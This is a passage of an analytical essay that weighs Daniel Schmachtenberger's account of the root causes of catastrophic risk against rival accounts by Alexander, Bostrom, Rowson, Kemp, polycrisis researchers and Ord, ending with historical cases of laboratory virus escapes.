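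Hagens calls the whole arrangement the superorganism, meaning the combined behaviour of some eight billion people who, as families, companies and states, pursue financial gain and in doing so burn more fuel. In his view, no politician or billionaire is steering it. That October, again on The Great Simplification (2022), Schmachtenberger said that the superorganism and his own generator functions were probably the same thing seen from different perspectives. The two ideas overlap a good deal on overfishing and climate change, but they are harder to equate on nuclear weapons, because a state that builds warheads out of fear of its neighbour is not mainly after profit.

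### Breaking, building and checking

In the 2019 interview with Rutt, Schmachtenberger adds that it is much easier to break things than to build them. He and Rutt link this to the second law of thermodynamics, under which an isolated system tends towards disorder. There are vastly more ways to arrange bricks in a heap than in a house, so a random push is far more likely to damage a house than to improve it.

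The principle has exceptions. An ordinary laptop can take a fraction of a second to encrypt a message so that nobody without the key can read it, which makes protecting the message far easier than attacking it. Some kinds of destruction also require a great deal of building beforehand, as with the first atomic bomb. Unlike rivalry, the ease of breaking things doesn't give anyone a reason to break them. It makes accidents and attacks more dangerous, but something else has to cause them.

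Schmachtenberger describes another imbalance, between inventing a technology and checking its side effects. The plough relieved local famines and contributed to the spread of deserts. The internal combustion engine rid cities of horse manure, but it led to oil spills, wars over oil and climate change. In each case people solved a narrow problem with something powerful enough to affect much else. An inventor needs only one design that works, while a safety analyst has to consider everything the design might affect, for as long as anyone uses it.

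He puts this in mathematical terms, telling Rutt that safety analysis is "NP hard", while inventing is polynomial. These terms come from computer science and describe how fast the work grows with the size of a problem. For a problem of size *n*, a method that takes *n*³ steps is polynomial, and when *n* is 60 it takes 216,000 steps. Trying every combination of *n* on-off switches takes 2ⁿ steps, which for 60 switches is more than a billion billion. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

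To prove his claim, Schmachtenberger would have to state safety analysis as an exact problem and show how to translate a known NP-hard problem into it. He does neither in the interview. Both are possible for a simplified case. Suppose a machine has *n* switches and a known circuit determines which settings make it fail. Finding out whether any setting makes it fail is a standard NP-hard problem.

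Even that would not establish the contrast he wants, because inventing can be NP-hard too, as in finding the best layout for a computer chip. NP-hardness also describes the worst cases. Most real circuits are easier to check, so engineers routinely check ones with many thousands of switches.

His better point is that nobody can list all the switches of a real technology, however much computing time they have. In 2023 he said that no one can prove in advance that they have thought of everything, but that companies use this as an excuse not to try, even though they could forecast harm much better than they do. Rutt accepted the remark about NP-hardness but supported it with a separate problem. In some systems, tiny differences at the start lead to completely different results, so prediction fails however fast the computer is.

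Rutt also saw a problem here, and asked Schmachtenberger how anyone could judge a proposed change to society if its effects are so unpredictable. He asked about sociopaths at the same time, and Schmachtenberger answered only that question. The question about judging changes still needs an answer, because a world without private property would have side effects too.

### How the list changed

Schmachtenberger has described the underlying causes in several ways. The Civilization Emerging blog text that lists two causes is undated, but both were in circulation by early 2019. In *Solving a generation functions of existential risk*, a forum post of February 1, Prljic (2019) recommended a three-part podcast with Schmachtenberger and listed both causes among its topics. An undated overview of risks, also from Civilization Emerging, gives a looser set of examples.

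| Date | Where | Underlying causes |
|---|---|---|
| By February 2019 | Civilization Emerging (blog text) and Future Thinkers | Rivalry multiplied by exponential technology; complicated systems consuming complex ones |
| August 2019 | The Jim Rutt Show | Rivalry multiplied by exponential technology; complicated systems consuming complex ones; breaking being easier than building |
| Undated | Civilization Emerging (overview of risks) | Perverse incentives; broken feedback loops; win-lose contests multiplied by exponential technology; short-term incentives in long-term matters; "etc." |
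| 2021 | Notes to Your Undivided Attention | Rivalry; a finite substrate; exponential technology |
| 2023 | The Great Simplification | Narrow goal-seeking, with growth as its result |

The 2021 set is the best known, but its wording may be the programme's rather than his own. Other people have made their own selections. The overview essay *Metacrisis*, for example, names perverse economic incentives and multipolar traps. Hagens still used the phrase "generator functions" when he introduced Schmachtenberger on The Great Simplification (2024), but did not list them.

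Schmachtenberger regards at least some of these versions as restatements. On Future Thinkers, he says one can also trace the risks to groups that make worse decisions as they grow, or to a poor relationship between what people can do and how they choose. He calls these different lenses on the same two causes.

Rivalry and the depletion of living systems are separate causes, because removing one would not remove the other. Two nuclear powers could recycle everything they use and still destroy each other, and a people without rivals can still exhaust its soil. A list therefore needs both. The role of technology is less settled. In the early version, Schmachtenberger says that nobody can stop technology and that it multiplies the harm rivalry does. If a list counts technology as a separate cause, readers may ask whether people could slow it down, so the change in wording affects what they might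 try to do. The 2021 set no longer includes the ease of breaking things.

The 2023 version is a bigger change. Hagens suggested that the drive for growth lay beneath everything else, and Schmachtenberger replied that growth results from people pursuing narrow goals. Rivals build up ever larger surpluses to feel secure against one another, so the whole economy grows even though none of them set out to grow it. If this is right, growth is mostly a product of rivalry and does not need its own place on the list.

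Narrow goal-seeking also covers the farmers without rivals, who want a good harvest and overlook the soil. But it is hard to say what it excludes, because in almost any disaster that humans cause, somebody wanted one thing and neglected another. It also gives less guidance than the earlier versions. A government can try to limit a fishing fleet or require factories to recycle, but it is much less clear how a government would make everyone's goals broad enough.

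### The claim that nothing is missing

Schmachtenberger makes his strongest claim for the list in 2019, when he tells Rutt that one could set out the three generator functions and prove "that there are no risks that are not a result of those things". The proof would take longer than they had, so he names groups of risks instead, including environmental damage, large-scale war, economic collapse, and disasters involving AI or biotechnology. He does not seem to have published a proof since, and in the later conversations with Hagens he relies on examples and analogies.

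He also says that solving the three would be both necessary and sufficient for a civilization that does not destroy itself. Solving them is necessary if any one of them, left alone, would eventually end civilization. It is sufficient only if no catastrophe could happen once all three were gone. That is far harder to show, and a list of examples can't establish it. Rivalry may make an accident more likely by leading a laboratory to hurry, and one could fairly call that accident a result of rivalry, but an unhurried laboratory can have accidents too.

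His written statements differ on which risks the claim covers. The blog text says that "all (human induced)" existential and catastrophic risks are symptoms of its two causes. The overview of risks says "[almost] all" (brackets in the original). The two phrases may mean the same thing, because the overview also includes natural dangers such as volcanoes. But the overview ends its list of causes with "etc.", so the list can't be proved complete.

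It is also unclear which risks count as human-induced. The overview describes solar storms like the Carrington event of 1859 as almost certainly existential because of the technology they would disrupt. Such a storm is natural, but it would hardly affect a society without power grids. If these storms count as human-induced, the theory can explain them by the fragility of built systems. Excluding them would make the claim that the list is complete easier to defend, but it would leave out a danger that Schmachtenberger takes very seriously.

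Schmachtenberger would not need the list to be complete if it covered most of the danger. In the May 2022 conversation he compares civilization to an ageing patient. Curing the patient's heart disease adds perhaps a year of life, because cancer, diabetes or Alzheimer's disease would soon follow, so it makes more sense to treat the ageing. If ten separate dangers each had a 0.1 percent chance of ending civilization in any year, the total risk would be about 1 percent a year and the average wait for disaster about 100 years. Removing one danger would lengthen the wait only to about 111 years, which is consistent with his comparison.

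The result changes greatly if the dangers are unequal. If one has a chance of 0.91 percent a year and the other nine have 0.01 percent each, the total is still 1 percent, but removing the largest lengthens the average wait to more than 1,100 years. Schmachtenberger expects new technology to keep adding dangers, which would shorten that time. How much a society gains by dealing with one danger at a time therefore depends on how unequal the dangers are and how quickly new ones appear, and he gives no estimate of either.

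## Other explanations of where catastrophic risk comes from

Whether a society should treat underlying causes or deal with dangers one at a time depends partly on the kind of cause. Imagine a town where houses keep burning down. If one electrician wired every house badly, the wiring is a root cause, and the fires will continue until somebody replaces it. If the summers are unusually dry, drought is a risk factor. It makes fires more likely, whether a stove or a cigarette starts them, but some houses would burn in a wet year too. If the houses stand so close together that flames jump from roof to roof, much of the damage comes from fire spreading through a network. The town can then limit the damage by widening the streets, even without knowing how the fires start.

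Schmachtenberger thinks he has found root causes of catastrophic risk. Other writers propose different ones, or see only risk factors and networks, and they would start with very different remedies.

### Competition that uses up everything else

The account closest to Schmachtenberger's is Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch", the 2014 essay that popularized the term multipolar trap. In the Bible, Moloch is a god to whom people sacrifice children. Alexander gives competition this name because it rewards people for giving up the things they love.

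One of Alexander's examples is an island of rats that have plenty of food at first and spend their spare time making art. Once the island is full, rats that give up art to search for food leave more offspring than the others. Eventually no rat makes art, and any that tried to revive it would die out. The survivors are no better fed than before, because their competitors have given up art too. Alexander thinks firms, armies and politicians often behave in the same way. One of them sacrifices a value to gain an advantage, and the rest have to copy it, which removes the advantage and leaves all of them without the value.

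He then gives four reasons why this hasn't already reduced life to bare subsistence. Resources are sometimes so plentiful that nobody has to compete hard. Bodies have limits, so an employer gains nothing by working people until they collapse. Firms and politicians often win by giving people what they want. Finally, people can coordinate, mostly through governments that make and enforce rules.

Alexander expects technology to gradually remove most of these brakes. A coffee plantation, for example, must pay enough to attract pickers and must grow coffee that customers will buy. If a robot picks the coffee instead, the pickers' wishes no longer affect profits. If a new pesticide slowly poisons customers without their knowledge, their interests no longer affect profits either. Coordination is the remaining brake, and he doubts that it will keep up with technology.

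Alexander thinks a community that renounced dangerous research would eventually lose to outsiders who continued it, so he doesn't put his hopes in better treaties or a gentler culture. He would put his effort into building a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is powerful enough to end the competition for good. This is his main difference from Schmachtenberger, who regards concentrated, unchecked power as one of the two bad futures. Schmachtenberger also fears that civilization will destroy itself, while Alexander fears that it might go on growing, rich and efficient, with nobody left in it who enjoys anything. Alexander's argument therefore doesn't depend on how much harm the planet can absorb.

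A reply called *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish people, and that people who were 95 percent selfish would reach a much happier result. We can check this with the earlier model of a race, in which an actor gained 2 by racing and nine others each lost 1. If the actor counts a loss to somebody else as 5 percent as bad as a loss to itself, the nine losses weigh only 0.45, less than its gain of 2, so it still races. If 1,000 others each lost 1, their losses would weigh 50, and it would hold back. A little kindness can therefore do a lot to prevent harm that spreads over many people, as with climate change, but only if people care a thousand times more about a million victims than about a thousand, and most people don't. Alexander could also answer that competitors can sacrifice kindness too.

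### Discoveries that the present world cannot handle

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), describes some disasters that, unlike Alexander's, don't require competition. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they've drawn it, and Bostrom thinks only luck has kept them from drawing a black one.

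To show what one might look like, he imagines that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Governments could not keep the method secret for long, because any good physics student might rediscover it. They also could not remove all the glass, metal and batteries from the world. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, thousands of people would want to.

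Nick Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Many people act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means at least the death of 15 percent of the world's people or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, a threshold well short of extinction.

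Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Example | Does it need rivalry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | A weapon is so destructive and easy to use that the few people who want to use it devastate civilization | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | No |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors are able to devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so | Nuclear arsenals that favour whoever strikes first | Yes |
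| Type-2b | A great many people each gain by doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Yes, in Schmachtenberger's broad sense |
| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people use it in good faith | A physics experiment that turns the planet into strange matter | No |

A Type-1 vulnerability depends on how easy a weapon is to make and how much it destroys. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a germ that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be gone within a few years. The attackers need not be competing with anybody, so even a united world would face this risk. Rivalry could still make it worse, for example if a state refused to control dangerous materials for fear of falling behind.

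His definition of Type-0 is strict. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations correctly showed that it wouldn't. If the mistake had been in those calculations instead, and the atmosphere could burn, the first nuclear test would have killed everyone.

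Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project scientists had found a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. He would attribute the resulting disaster at least partly to failed coordination, rather than to accident alone. A Type-0 disaster is one that would have happened even if people had coordinated well. This distinction helps in judging Schmachtenberger's claims because it separates accidents that rivalry makes more likely from those that would happen without it.

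Bostrom considers changing people's motives, as Schmachtenberger hopes to do, and doubts that it would help much with Type-1. He estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people, ten million, or everyone alive, and he treats each such step as about equally likely. Devastation could therefore require anywhere from one attacker to many thousands. Halving the number of willing attackers helps only if there were enough of them before and too few afterward. If the number required could vary by a factor of 10,000, and each tenfold step counts equally, a factor of two covers about 7.5 percent of that range.

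Bostrom is nearly as doubtful about Type-2b. Suppose a harmful device saves its users some fraction of their income, and civilization collapses if half the world uses it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 percent might be enough to tempt that many people. If people became twice as unselfish and it took 2 percent to tempt them, the change would prevent disaster only when the saving was between 1 and 2 percent. He is more hopeful about Type-2a, where it might be enough for a few governments to become more peaceful.

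Bostrom also rejects halting all technological development, which he thinks is unrealistic and would be so harmful as to be an existential catastrophe itself. He favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For instance, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. But he thinks the world can protect itself against vulnerabilities in general only through much stronger policing and global governance.

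Bostrom's most extreme illustration is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers step in. At $140 a person each year, it would cost less than 1 percent of world output. This closely resembles the future that Schmachtenberger calls oppression. Bostrom warns that a bad ideology might permanently capture a world government. He says only that nobody should be confident his hypothesis is false, not that it is true or that the world should accept that risk. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

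### Worldview and education beneath rivalry

Several writers on the metacrisis think that no reform will last unless people's motives and understanding change first. In *Prefixing the World*, Jonathan Rowson supports his view that people misread reality by quoting the novelist Robert Pirsig, who wrote that if people tear down a factory but keep the way of thinking that produced it, they will build another. Schmachtenberger similarly argues that removing a danger won't help for long if the incentives that produced it remain. Rowson applies the same reasoning to the incentives themselves, which he thinks will return unless people's thinking changes.

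In *Tasting the Pickle*, Rowson (2021) had already described emotional, educational and spiritual sides to the crisis, including the lack of any meaningful global "We". He would start with education in the broad sense of the German word *Bildung*, which covers moral, civic and artistic development as well as knowledge. He wants people to keep using political and economic tools, but he expects a new government or economic system to fail without a change in how people see themselves.

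Zak Stein puts education at the centre too. According to the overview essay *Metacrisis*, he divides the metacrisis into crises of meaning, sense-making, capability and legitimacy. Roughly, people no longer agree on what life is for or what is true, too few have the skills that society needs, and many doubt that those in charge have a right to be. Stein thinks all four come from a failure to pass culture from one generation to the next. He and Schmachtenberger founded the Civilization Research Institute together, though their explanations differ.

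Rufus Pollock and Rosie Bell give the most detailed version in a 2025 paper for Life Itself. They arrange the causes in three layers. The top layer consists of visible crises such as climate change and AI risk. The middle layer consists of failures of collective action, including multipolar traps, and badly designed incentives, as when a city pays people for dead rats and they start to breed rats. The bottom layer consists of the beliefs of modern culture and older human tendencies such as greed and fear. A website from the same group, also called *Metacrisis*, applies this to the climate. People who believe they are fundamentally separate from one another and from nature see other nations as rivals, so they fail to cooperate on emissions and dismiss harm to nature as somebody else's problem.

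History is a problem for this explanation because rivalry is much older than modern beliefs. By the third century BC, Chinese states had spent generations raising ever larger armies and copying one another's weapons. Pollock and Bell can reply that modern culture only amplifies greed and fear, but if greed and fear are the main causes of rivalry, replacing modern beliefs will not end it. They also say, on the Life Itself page that introduces their paper, that collective action problems are generally "by far the most significant" of the middle-layer causes and the hardest to address. That brings them quite close to Schmachtenberger in practice, though they place the ultimate cause elsewhere.

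In September 2023, Schmachtenberger answered explanations of this kind in *The Psychological Drivers of the Metacrisis*, a filmed conversation with the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist and the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke. McGilchrist argues that a narrow, grasping kind of attention, which he associates with the left half of the brain, makes people see the world as a collection of parts to use. Vervaeke is more concerned with a loss of meaning. He finds that his students know where to go for information but can't say where they go for wisdom.

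Schmachtenberger suggested that the grasping outlook came to dominate by selection, much as the plough did, because a culture that sees a forest as timber and people as labour outgrows and outfights one that doesn't. He said that what Native Americans held sacred did not matter much against the colonizers' weapons. He concluded that "promoting wisdom where it will always lose game theoretically is not that interesting". The overview essay illustrates this argument with the wise company that loses its market, but Schmachtenberger was speaking of whole cultures and civilizations.

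McGilchrist thought it might be enough to convince about 3 percent of the world's influential people. Schmachtenberger replied that these people might be the hardest to convince, given what it takes to become influential. Vervaeke pointed to experiments in which many people choose to get nothing, and leave a partner with nothing, rather than accept 20 while the partner gets 40, because the split is unfair. Agreements need people who will accept a loss to punish unfairness if they are to last, but a student's willingness to give up 20 in an experiment is weak evidence that a state would give up a weapon.

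Britain's campaign against the slave trade is a better reason to doubt that wisdom always loses. Britain banned its own trade in 1807, even though Portuguese and Spanish traders could take over the business. It then used its navy for decades to suppress the trade of others. Moral conviction changed the conduct of a leading power, which then constrained its competitors. Admittedly, Britain had the world's strongest navy, which fits another point Schmachtenberger made in Oxford, that wisdom has to restrain power and needs power to do it.

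His reply is therefore effective against anyone who expects private virtue to spread by example, but less so against Rowson, who, according to the overview essay, sees inner change as a way of solving collective action problems. Rowson cites Ostrom's research on shared resources. Communities that manage such resources well need both rules and members who trust one another enough to make and keep them.

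### A few powerful actors

Schmachtenberger's remark about influential people suggests another explanation, that those people are the problem. Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies at the University of Cambridge, argues that most catastrophic risk comes from a small set of powerful states, companies and other groups, and that it is misleading to blame humanity at large. Most people have never had a vote on nuclear weapons, fossil fuel production or the development of advanced AI. The United States and Russia own nearly nine-tenths of the world's nuclear warheads, a fairly small number of companies produce most of the world's fossil fuels, and only a handful of companies can build the most advanced AI.

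In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp uses the name Goliath for a society in which some people dominate others to control their labour and resources. He thinks such societies arose where rulers could easily seize and store resources such as grain, a few people could monopolize the best weapons, and geography made it hard for everyone else to leave. The people at the top then took more and more, fought one another for position, and left the society too weak and unequal to survive shocks. Kemp thinks ordinary people were often better off after an early state collapsed. He doesn't expect that to be true next time, because today's societies depend on one another and some of them have nuclear weapons.

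Kemp would begin by spreading power more widely, for example through citizens' assemblies chosen by lot and limits on personal wealth. He thinks a jury of ordinary citizens would never have let oil companies hide what they knew about climate change.

Kemp shares many of Schmachtenberger's concerns, including the fear that civilization will destroy itself, but they disagree about whether rivalry or hierarchy came first. Schmachtenberger would say that rivalry between groups produced hierarchy, because groups with kings and generals beat groups without them. Kemp considers domination the deeper problem. In his view, rulers who want power and status start most of the races, and the people harmed by them have little say. If Kemp is right, a country whose citizens controlled its weapons and industries should race much less, whereas Schmachtenberger's account implies that it would feel the same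 pressure as any other country.

The evidence for Kemp's view is mixed. In 1947, Prime Minister Clement Attlee and a few ministers secretly decided that Britain would build an atomic bomb, as Kemp would expect. But the public is not always more cautious than its leaders. In August 1945, 85 percent of Americans polled by Gallup approved of using atomic bombs on Japanese cities. In 2018, mass protests in France, mostly by people who were far from rich, forced the government to abandon a fuel tax increase.

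Kemp's argument also depends on dangerous technology remaining expensive. Few states have nuclear weapons, partly because enriching uranium takes a large industry. If a small team could make a deadly virus with ordinary equipment, many people could cause a catastrophe, and sharing political power more equally would not by itself stop them.

### Crises that set one another off

Researchers who study polycrisis doubt that any single cause, whether a class of people or a principle, can adequately explain catastrophic risk. In *Global polycrisis*, Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) begin by distinguishing slow stresses from fast triggers. A stress, such as rising debt or a warming climate, gradually makes a system less stable. A crisis begins when a trigger, a sudden event such as an invasion or a bank failure, pushes the weakened system out of its normal state.

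They describe three ways in which crises in different systems become connected. One stress can weaken several systems at once, as climate change does to farming and public health. A crisis in one system can set off a crisis in another, as when Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised food and energy prices far from the fighting. The effects can also run in both directions, as when hunger leads to conflict and conflict leads to more hunger.

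The connections between crises can matter more than the original causes. Suppose two crises each have a 10 percent chance of starting on their own in a given year. If they are unconnected, both will start in 1 percent of years. If instead each has a 50 percent chance of setting off the other when only one starts on its own, both will start in 10 percent of years. Halving the chance that one of them starts on its own would reduce this only to 7.5 percent, but cutting the connection would bring it back down to 1 percent. This invented example shows why these researchers would first look for links that governments can weaken, for example by storing grain or making sure that a country doesn't depend on a single supplier of gas.

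In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) extend this way of thinking to the worst outcomes. They separate hazards, such as a new virus, from vulnerabilities, such as hospitals with no spare beds, and argue that the global system produces much of both. Schmachtenberger's worries about fragile supply chains fit easily into this framework, but his claim that a few causes lie behind all these risks does not, because in a network an effect can also be a cause. For example, rivalry may lead to ecological damage, and the resulting scarcity may lead to more rivalry.

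Rowson objects in *Prefixing the World* that the idea of polycrisis turns people into despairing spectators of a world too complicated to change. That seems unfair to researchers who propose building grain stores. His objection is stronger against people who use the word only to say that many things are going wrong. *The social pathology of polycrisis* treats the existence of a root cause as an open question that studying the whole system might help to answer. That is reasonable, because the scheme of stresses and triggers allows for one stress that weakens nearly every system. Schmachtenberger could say that rivalry is that stress, but he would need measurements, not just a diagram of the network, to show that it does more damage than the others.

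The search for a root cause can also end in something much like a network of causes. The philosopher Nicholas Hedlund finds causes of the metacrisis in psychology, culture, biology and society all at once. The overview essay *Metacrisis* raises the problem that, with so many roots, it's hard to say how his metacrisis differs from a polycrisis.

### Separate risks and what raises them

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examines existential risks one by one, from asteroids and volcanoes to nuclear war, climate change, engineered pandemics and AI, and gives each a rough probability for the next hundred years. He estimates that AI poses the largest risk and natural disasters a far smaller one. He would therefore give most attention to the largest risks, after allowing for how much anyone can do about them and how many people are already working on them.

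A list of separate risks leaves out conditions that make several of them worse. Ord calls these risk factors, a term from medicine. Smoking, for example, is not itself a disease, but it raises the chance of several diseases. He measures a factor's contribution by comparing the chance of existential catastrophe as things stand with the chance if the factor were at its lowest level. In symbols, the contribution is

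P(catastrophe | factor at its present level) − P(catastrophe | factor at its lowest level).

War between great powers is Ord's main example of a risk factor. It might never kill everybody directly, but it could lead states to develop new weapons, rush dangerous technology and stop cooperating on everything else. Ord guesses that guaranteed peace between the great powers would remove about a tenth of all existential risk this century, which is more than most single risks contribute. He also looks for security factors, which reduce several risks, and good international institutions might be one.

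Contributions of this kind don't have to add up to 100 percent. Suppose a disaster can happen only if a state runs a secret weapons laboratory and the staff are careless. Removing either the secrecy or the carelessness would prevent it, so each contributes 100 percent of the risk. Similarly, even if ending rivalry would prevent a disaster, rivalry may not be its only cause or the easiest one to remove.

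Ord would probably accept rivalry as a major risk factor. His estimate for great-power war covers only part of rivalry, which also includes competition between companies and conflicts that never become wars. But calling something a risk factor means only that risk would fall without it. Schmachtenberger makes the stronger claim that the risks humans create would disappear without his generator functions, and that new ones will keep coming as long as those functions remain.

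Like Schmachtenberger, Ord thinks that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom, and he doesn't expect humanity to deal with new dangers one after another forever. He wants it to reach what he calls existential security, a state in which risk is low and stays low, and then to take its time deciding what kind of future it wants. But he thinks people can work towards that now by reducing particular risks, with institutions that exist or that they can build.

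### Where the accounts conflict

Some of these differences are matters of emphasis. Ord could accept that crises interact, and Pollock and Bell already accept that multipolar traps matter. On other points, the explanations contradict each other.

The sharpest conflict is over concentrated power. Alexander hopes for a single benevolent AI, and Bostrom thinks that some technologies would leave the world no defence except close surveillance and strong global government. Kemp would expect the rulers of such a world to be its greatest danger. Schmachtenberger shares Bostrom's view of the threat and Kemp's distrust of concentrated power, so he needs a third attractor. Much depends on how easy mass destruction becomes. If only large organizations can cause a catastrophe, watching everybody else adds a risk of tyranny and removes little danger. But spreading power more widely does not solve the problem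 if a handful of people can cause one at home.

They also disagree about whether a peaceful and cooperative world would be safe. Bostrom says it would not, because its people could still make an honest mistake or fail to stop a murderer. Ord and the polycrisis researchers would also say no, because accidents and natural shocks could still happen. Schmachtenberger could attribute some of these dangers to fragility or to how easy it is to break things.

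A third dispute is over whether people's values can change before the competition between people does. Rowson, Stein, Pollock and Bell think they can and must. Alexander thinks competition will wear down any value that makes people less competitive, and Schmachtenberger largely agrees, although his plan starts with a small group of people who live differently. The British campaign against the slave trade suggests that values can sometimes change first, at least when those who hold them are strong enough to impose them on others.

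Finally, Ord would count preventing engineered pandemics as a lasting reduction in total risk, while Schmachtenberger would expect another danger to take their place before long. This disagreement affects how a government should spend its money today. Better vaccines and air filters are an excellent investment if new dangers appear once in a century, but if they appear every few years, much more of the money should go into arms control and other ways of changing what rivals stand to gain.

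## Does the list cover every major risk?

Changing what rivals stand to gain is a good use of a government's money only if rivalry causes most of the danger. Schmachtenberger told Rutt that every catastrophic risk comes from his generator functions. One way to check this is to ask, for each risk, whether the disaster could still happen in today's world if people stopped trying to get ahead at one another's expense, if the economy stopped growing, or if nobody had powerful technology. If it could, would it be much less likely?

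The word "cause" can mean several things here. Suppose a small child wanders through an open gate and drowns in a garden pool. The water is a necessary cause, because drowning cannot happen without it. It is not a sufficient cause, which would guarantee the result, because most pools never have a drowning. The open gate is neither, because children can climb over locked gates and most open gates lead to no accident. But far fewer children would drown if every family in town locked its gate, so the open gate is a difference-maker, a cause whose removal greatly changes the chance of the result.

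If every human-made disaster needed at least one of the three generator functions, a civilization without any of them would be safe from such disasters. But Schmachtenberger says that nobody can stop technology, so his remedy has to work by ending rivalry and the need for growth. His list formally covers a disaster that needs only technology, but such a disaster could still happen in the world he wants to build.

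The table gives rough judgements. Each entry describes today's world with only one thing changed, and "powerful technology" means any technology that people did not have in 1750.

| Risk | If rivalry ended | If growth ended | If powerful technology disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Almost impossible | Nearly as likely | Impossible |
| Severe climate change | Possible, but much easier to stop | Slower, but still serious | Almost impossible |
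| Pandemic engineered by a state | Very unlikely | Nearly as likely | Impossible |
| Pandemic engineered by a lone attacker | Perhaps somewhat less likely | Nearly as likely | Impossible |
| Laboratory accident | Somewhat less likely | Nearly as likely | Impossible |
| AI that pursues the wrong goals | Less likely | Nearly as likely | Impossible |
| People gradually losing influence to AI | Much less likely | Somewhat less likely | Impossible |
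| Permanent oppressive world rule | Possibly more likely | Nearly as likely | Unlikely to last |
| Asteroid or supervolcano | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged, or slightly worse |

### Where the list works best

Nuclear war fits the theory very well. Countries that did not see one another as threats would have no reason to fight, and a warhead that went off by accident would be a local disaster rather than the start of a war. A state-engineered pandemic fits just as well, because a government has little reason to make a plague except to attack or threaten an enemy.

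Climate change fits the list less neatly. Rivalry makes it much harder for countries to agree on cutting emissions, but a united world could still burn too much coal if its people didn't understand the danger or cared more about cheap energy now than about people not yet born. Schmachtenberger can call this rivalry too, since he includes gains that damage what everyone shares. But a treaty between rivals would not solve the problem, because one side would be people who are not yet born.

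This is also the one risk in the table for which growth matters a great deal. In 1900 the world emitted about 2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. If emissions had stayed at that level, the total since then would be about 250 billion tonnes, enough to warm the planet by roughly 0.1°C. Actual warming is well over 1°C, so growth caused most of it. Ending growth today would achieve much less, because constant emissions of nearly 40 billion tonnes a year would still add almost 0.2°C every decade.

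Growth affects the other risks mostly indirectly, such as by paying for more laboratories and data centres. The table would support the theory better if it included soil loss, overfishing and water shortages, which depend directly on how much people take. These problems are serious, but it is harder to see how any of them alone would end civilization.

### Attackers and accidents

Powerful technology makes a lone attacker dangerous, but it doesn't explain why anyone would attack. Someone who wants to die along with everyone else is not trying to get ahead, so such an attack is not rivalrous even in Schmachtenberger's broad sense.

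Real attackers can have mixed motives. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, expected its members to survive the end of the world, so one could call it rivalrous. Schmachtenberger could also say that a competitive society produces much of the despair and hatred behind such attacks. Civilization Emerging's overview of risks lists radicalization and trauma among the dangers to health. A kinder society would probably produce fewer killers, though Bostrom's estimate suggests this would reduce the risk only slightly.

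The same overview includes pandemics that biotechnology causes by accident, without any hostile motive. According to the overview, Schmachtenberger takes accidents so seriously because AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology might produce things that copy themselves, so a single failure could spread without limit.

The 1977 flu is the best-known candidate for a pandemic that began with a laboratory accident. H1N1, a type of flu, had vanished from humans in 1957. In May 1977 it reappeared in northeast China, and soon afterwards in the Soviet Union, before spreading around the world. Most people who fell ill were under about 25, because older people had been exposed to similar viruses before 1957 and still had some immunity.

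The strongest evidence is that the 1977 virus was genetically almost identical to samples from 1950. Influenza changes constantly as it passes between hosts, so a strain that had spread unnoticed for 27 years would look quite different from its ancestors. According to *The Re-Emergence of H1N1 Influenza Virus in 1977*, scientists at first considered whether the virus might have lain dormant or evolved slowly in animals, but now generally assume that an unidentified laboratory had kept it frozen.

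How it got out is less certain. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* gives two likely explanations, a laboratory accident or an escape from a trial of a live vaccine. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* treats an accidental release as established, while *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* describes the escape theories as unconfirmed. The genes are very good evidence that somebody stored the virus, but they can't show who did or what went wrong.

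The virus that causes SARS, the respiratory disease that spread from China in 2003, is known to have escaped six times over the following year from laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* attributes four of the escapes to a single laboratory in China and cites a count of 309 laboratory incidents between 2000 and 2021. Staff errors in following procedures contributed to 69.3 percent of those incidents.

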